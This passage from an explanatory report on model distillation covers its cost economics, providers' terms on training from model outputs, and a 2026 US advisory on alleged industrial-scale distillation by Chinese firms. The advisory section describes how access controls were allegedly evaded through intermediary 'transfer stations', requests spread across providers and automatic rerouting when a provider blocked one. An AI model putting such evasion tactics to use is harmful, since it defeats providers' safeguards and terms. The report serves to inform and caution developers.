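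Suppose a mistake costs $1. If the student makes one more mistake per 100 papers than the teacher, the break-even point rises to 1.25 million papers. If it makes two more, it never breaks even. If a person has to read every summary, as Elaraby and colleagues advise for legal work, one minute of reading at $50 an hour costs $0.83, about 40 times what it costs to generate the summary with the teacher.

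### Why parameter counts are a poor guide to cost

Papers on distillation routinely report how much smaller the student is, but they much less often report measured savings in money or electricity. A student with a hundredth of the parameters does not necessarily cost a hundredth as much to run.

Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. A 32-billion-parameter student that uses all its parameters does nearly as much arithmetic per token, although it needs far less memory.

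Models of similar size can also run at very different speeds. Schuhmann and colleagues fine-tuned two summarisers for a collection of about 100 million papers, and the one with 12 billion parameters processed text about 2.25 times as fast as the one with 14 billion. At NSPDI's price, processing a collection of that size with Claude would cost $2 million. A student at $0.002 per paper would cost $200,000, and one 2.25 times as fast on the same hardware would cost about $89,000. The fixed cost barely matters at that scale, so it is worth measuring speed before choosing the student.

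The length of the output often matters more than either. As described earlier, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student was about 100 times slower when it wrote out its reasoning than when it used a classifier. A student that learns its teacher's wordy style therefore saves less.

Idle time is the last difference. A customer of a commercial model pays only for the tokens it uses, whereas a developer who rents a GPU pays for every hour. If the GPU costs $G$ an hour, can process $r$ items an hour and is busy for a share $u$ of the time,

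$$c_{\text{student}} = \frac{G}{u \, r}$$

If a GPU costs $1 an hour and the student summarises 500 papers an hour, each paper costs $0.002 when the GPU is always busy. If the GPU is busy 10% of the time, each paper costs $0.02, the same as with the teacher. A GPU left on all year costs $8,760, enough to have Claude summarise 438,000 papers. Developers who can let work accumulate and run the GPU for a few hours a week avoid most of the cost of idle time.

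An L4 GPU draws at most 72 watts, so at 500 papers an hour it would use about 0.14 watt-hours per paper, not counting the rest of the computer. A developer can measure this but not the electricity a commercial teacher model uses, so a claimed percentage saving in energy is an estimate unless the developer ran both models.

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Distillation competes with several methods that need less work. For the online shop, they probably win.

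Suppose the shop's labelling prompt has 2,000 tokens of instructions, the average message has 40 tokens and the label has two. At Claude Opus 4.6's standard prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, each message costs about one cent, nearly all of it for reading the same instructions. Some providers offer *prompt caching*, in which they store the processed instructions and charge less for reusing them. If reuse costs a tenth of the normal price, a message costs $0.00125, and labelling 30,000 messages a year costs about $38. Even if the student cost nothing to run, it would take eight million messages to recover $10,000.

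A cheaper general model is another option. It needs a test set but no training data or pilots. The table compares total costs for NSPDI's task, assuming that this option costs $3,750 for the test set plus $0.005 per paper.

| Method | 100,000 papers | 1 million papers | 5 million papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 at batch prices | $2,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Cheaper general model | $4,250 | $8,750 | $28,750 |
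| Student | $10,200 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Student, with 20% of papers also sent to Claude | $10,600 | $16,000 | $40,000 |

The student saves money over the cheaper model only after about 2.1 million papers. By then a newer general model may outperform both, much as the untuned Gemma model described earlier outscored an older, larger distilled model.

*Quantisation* reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter with fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation can reduce accuracy, so the developer has to rerun the test, but it needs little or no training and can also be applied to a student model. NSPDI reports that its distilled model runs on one consumer GPU. For most consumer GPUs, this must be the 8-billion-parameter student, because the 70-billion-parameter one needs about 35 gigabytes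 even at 4 bits.

*Artifact Distillation* (2026) proposes another way to pass a frontier model's abilities to a small one, without training. It belongs with the prompted baselines from earlier sections, which sometimes matched or beat distilled students.

#### Sending only the hard inputs to the teacher

A developer can let the student handle most items and pass the doubtful ones to the teacher. If the student reads everything and then sends on a share $q$, the break-even point is

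$$N = \frac{F}{(1-q)\,c_{\text{teacher}} - c_{\text{student}}}$$

With $q = 20\%$, the break-even point is 10,000/0.014, or about 714,000 papers instead of 556,000. If a simple rule, such as a length limit, picks out the hard papers before the student reads them, the break-even point is about 694,000. In this example, using the student saves no money once it passes on 90% of the papers.

In return, the developer gets better answers. Suppose the shop's student is sure of its answers to 80% of the messages and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If the teacher answers the rest instead and gets 80% of them right, overall accuracy rises to 92%. In the news experiment described earlier, sending the short articles to the reasoning teacher also reduced unsupported claims.

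Sending the student's low-confidence messages to the teacher works only if the student tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Students trained on labels alone can be very confident and mostly wrong, as the calibration results on mathematics showed. The method also fails if the teacher tends to get the same messages wrong. The shop can check for both problems by plotting accuracy against the share of messages sent to the teacher, using the messages on which it compared the pilots.

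#### Leaving rules and facts outside the model

Singh and colleagues argue that for many business tasks, a small model should only extract the relevant details from the text, and a database and ordinary code should produce the answer instead of a large or distilled model. A large model can help write the rules beforehand, but it doesn't run while the system is in use. For a customer asking about a refund, the small model would extract the order number, and a program would look up the payment.

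Their supporting result is simple. If the code is correct and the database holds the facts, then the answer is right whenever the extraction is right, so

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le P(\text{wrong extraction})$$

The combined system is better if its extraction errors are fewer than the errors a student can't avoid without access to the database.

The argument is strong for tasks such as determining refund status or checking a claim against a written policy, but weaker for sorting complaints or summarising papers, where nobody can write the rule down. A second theorem, on computation, assumes that the small model cannot represent the task, so it gives little help in deciding whether that is true of a particular task. The comparison is also with students trained only on answers, without rationales. A developer could use distillation to train the extractor, so the argument is partly about what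 to distil.

### When price isn't the deciding factor

Some organisations can't send their data to an outside provider. NSPDI recommends its method for agencies that work on networks with no internet connection or that can't share data with outside AI services. Running the student on local hardware keeps data in-house during everyday use, but the teacher still has to process the training inputs. NSPDI avoided this problem by training on published papers, which aren't confidential. A hospital that wanted a student to process patient notes would have to find public notes, have the teacher generate some, or run an open-weight teacher on its own machines.

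Contracts can solve part of the privacy problem without a student model. OpenAI's services agreement bars the company from using customers' content to improve its services without their agreement, and bars customers from sending protected health information unless they sign a separate healthcare addendum. For US government customers, an addendum to the agreement requires OpenAI to run its models within the United States. An organisation that can accept such terms may not need a local model.

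A small local student may be the only practical choice when an application needs a fast response, even if it never reaches the break-even point. The half-price batch rate is useless if a customer is waiting for an answer, and a program that stops a machine when a sensor reading looks wrong can't depend on a network connection.

### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict training on their models' answers, though some restrictions are broader than others. Customers usually own the text a model writes for them, but they may still have agreed not to use it in certain ways.

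OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 bars business customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. There are two exceptions. Customers may use output to train models whose main purpose is to categorise, classify or organise data, as long as they do not distribute the models or sell access to them. They may also use it to fine-tune models that OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. The copy that the US General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026 has the same clause and exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, take priority over the agreement where the two conflict, but they add no rule about training on output.

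The shop's four-way message sorter falls under the exception for classifiers only if the shop keeps it in-house and doesn't sell it to other shops. A summariser is harder to place, because writing a summary is not obviously a way of organising data. A summariser outside the exception is allowed only if it doesn't compete with OpenAI, and the agreement doesn't define competing. A hospital's internal summariser seems far from OpenAI's business, while a summarising service sold to the public seems much closer. A developer planning anything in between should get an answer in writing.

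A customer who breaks the rule can lose access and also loses protection from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, which the agreement normally gives both sides. OpenAI separately promises to defend customers against claims that its output infringes someone's copyright. The service terms exclude output that the customer has modified or combined with other products, so the promise may not extend to what a student model writes.

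Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit using the service to build a competing product, including to train competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. They have no general exception for classifiers, but a classifier that sorts one shop's messages doesn't obviously compete with Claude. The company's usage policy may be stricter. According to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, the version effective on 12 November 2026 prohibits training other AI models on outputs without prior authorisation, whether or not those models compete with Anthropic's. If that summary is accurate, both the shop's classifier and a scientific summariser like NSPDI's need Anthropic's permission.

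Google's terms for the Gemini API bar customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it. As with OpenAI's terms, the difficulty is determining what counts as competing.

#### Open-weight teachers and training services

A developer who runs a downloadable teacher is bound by a licence instead of a service contract, and the terms can differ between versions of the same model. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allows distillation. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' output to improve other large language models. Its licence for Llama 3.1 dropped the ban, but anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output has to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The student also has a licence, so a Llama student trained on the output of another company's teacher is subject to two sets of conditions.

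Training services offer a third arrangement. OpenAI's second exception lets a customer use OpenAI's large models to teach OpenAI's smaller ones, which removes the question of competition. The student stays on OpenAI's servers, so the customer can't run it offline and OpenAI sets the price of each item. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* let customers download the weights of certain open models, including versions they have modified. Customers still have to make sure the training text came from a teacher model whose terms allow this use.

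### The 2026 dispute over Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI accused six Chinese companies of breaking terms like these. They say in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of requests, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

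The agencies describe distillation as "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", but object to the purpose, the scale and the means of access. They say the companies used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions. The companies also allegedly spread requests across many providers to avoid detection and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

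The notice lists models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek can't have used some of them to train the original R1. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, a month after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't distinguish between versions.

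*What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) traces the accusations back to OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek in early 2025 and notes that Anthropic called the later cases "illicit", not illegal. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

DeepSeek's researchers responded to the original accusation in 2025, telling reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations in the spring of 2026, before the agencies' notice, and said that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously.

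Most students in this literature come from a different kind of project. Anthropic's figure is more than 10,000 times the number of papers in NSPDI's training project, and NSPDI wanted a summariser, not a general rival to Claude. But the providers' terms depend on what the developer builds, so a small student that competes with its teacher can break them, while a classifier trained on a million messages may not.

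The dispute could still affect developers who follow the rules. The agencies advise US companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A shop that opens an account and labels 30,000 messages in an afternoon might look suspicious, and any altered answers would go into its training data. Getting written approval and using an established account should reduce that risk. Checking the teacher against a hand-labelled sample from every batch would show whether its accuracy had dropped.
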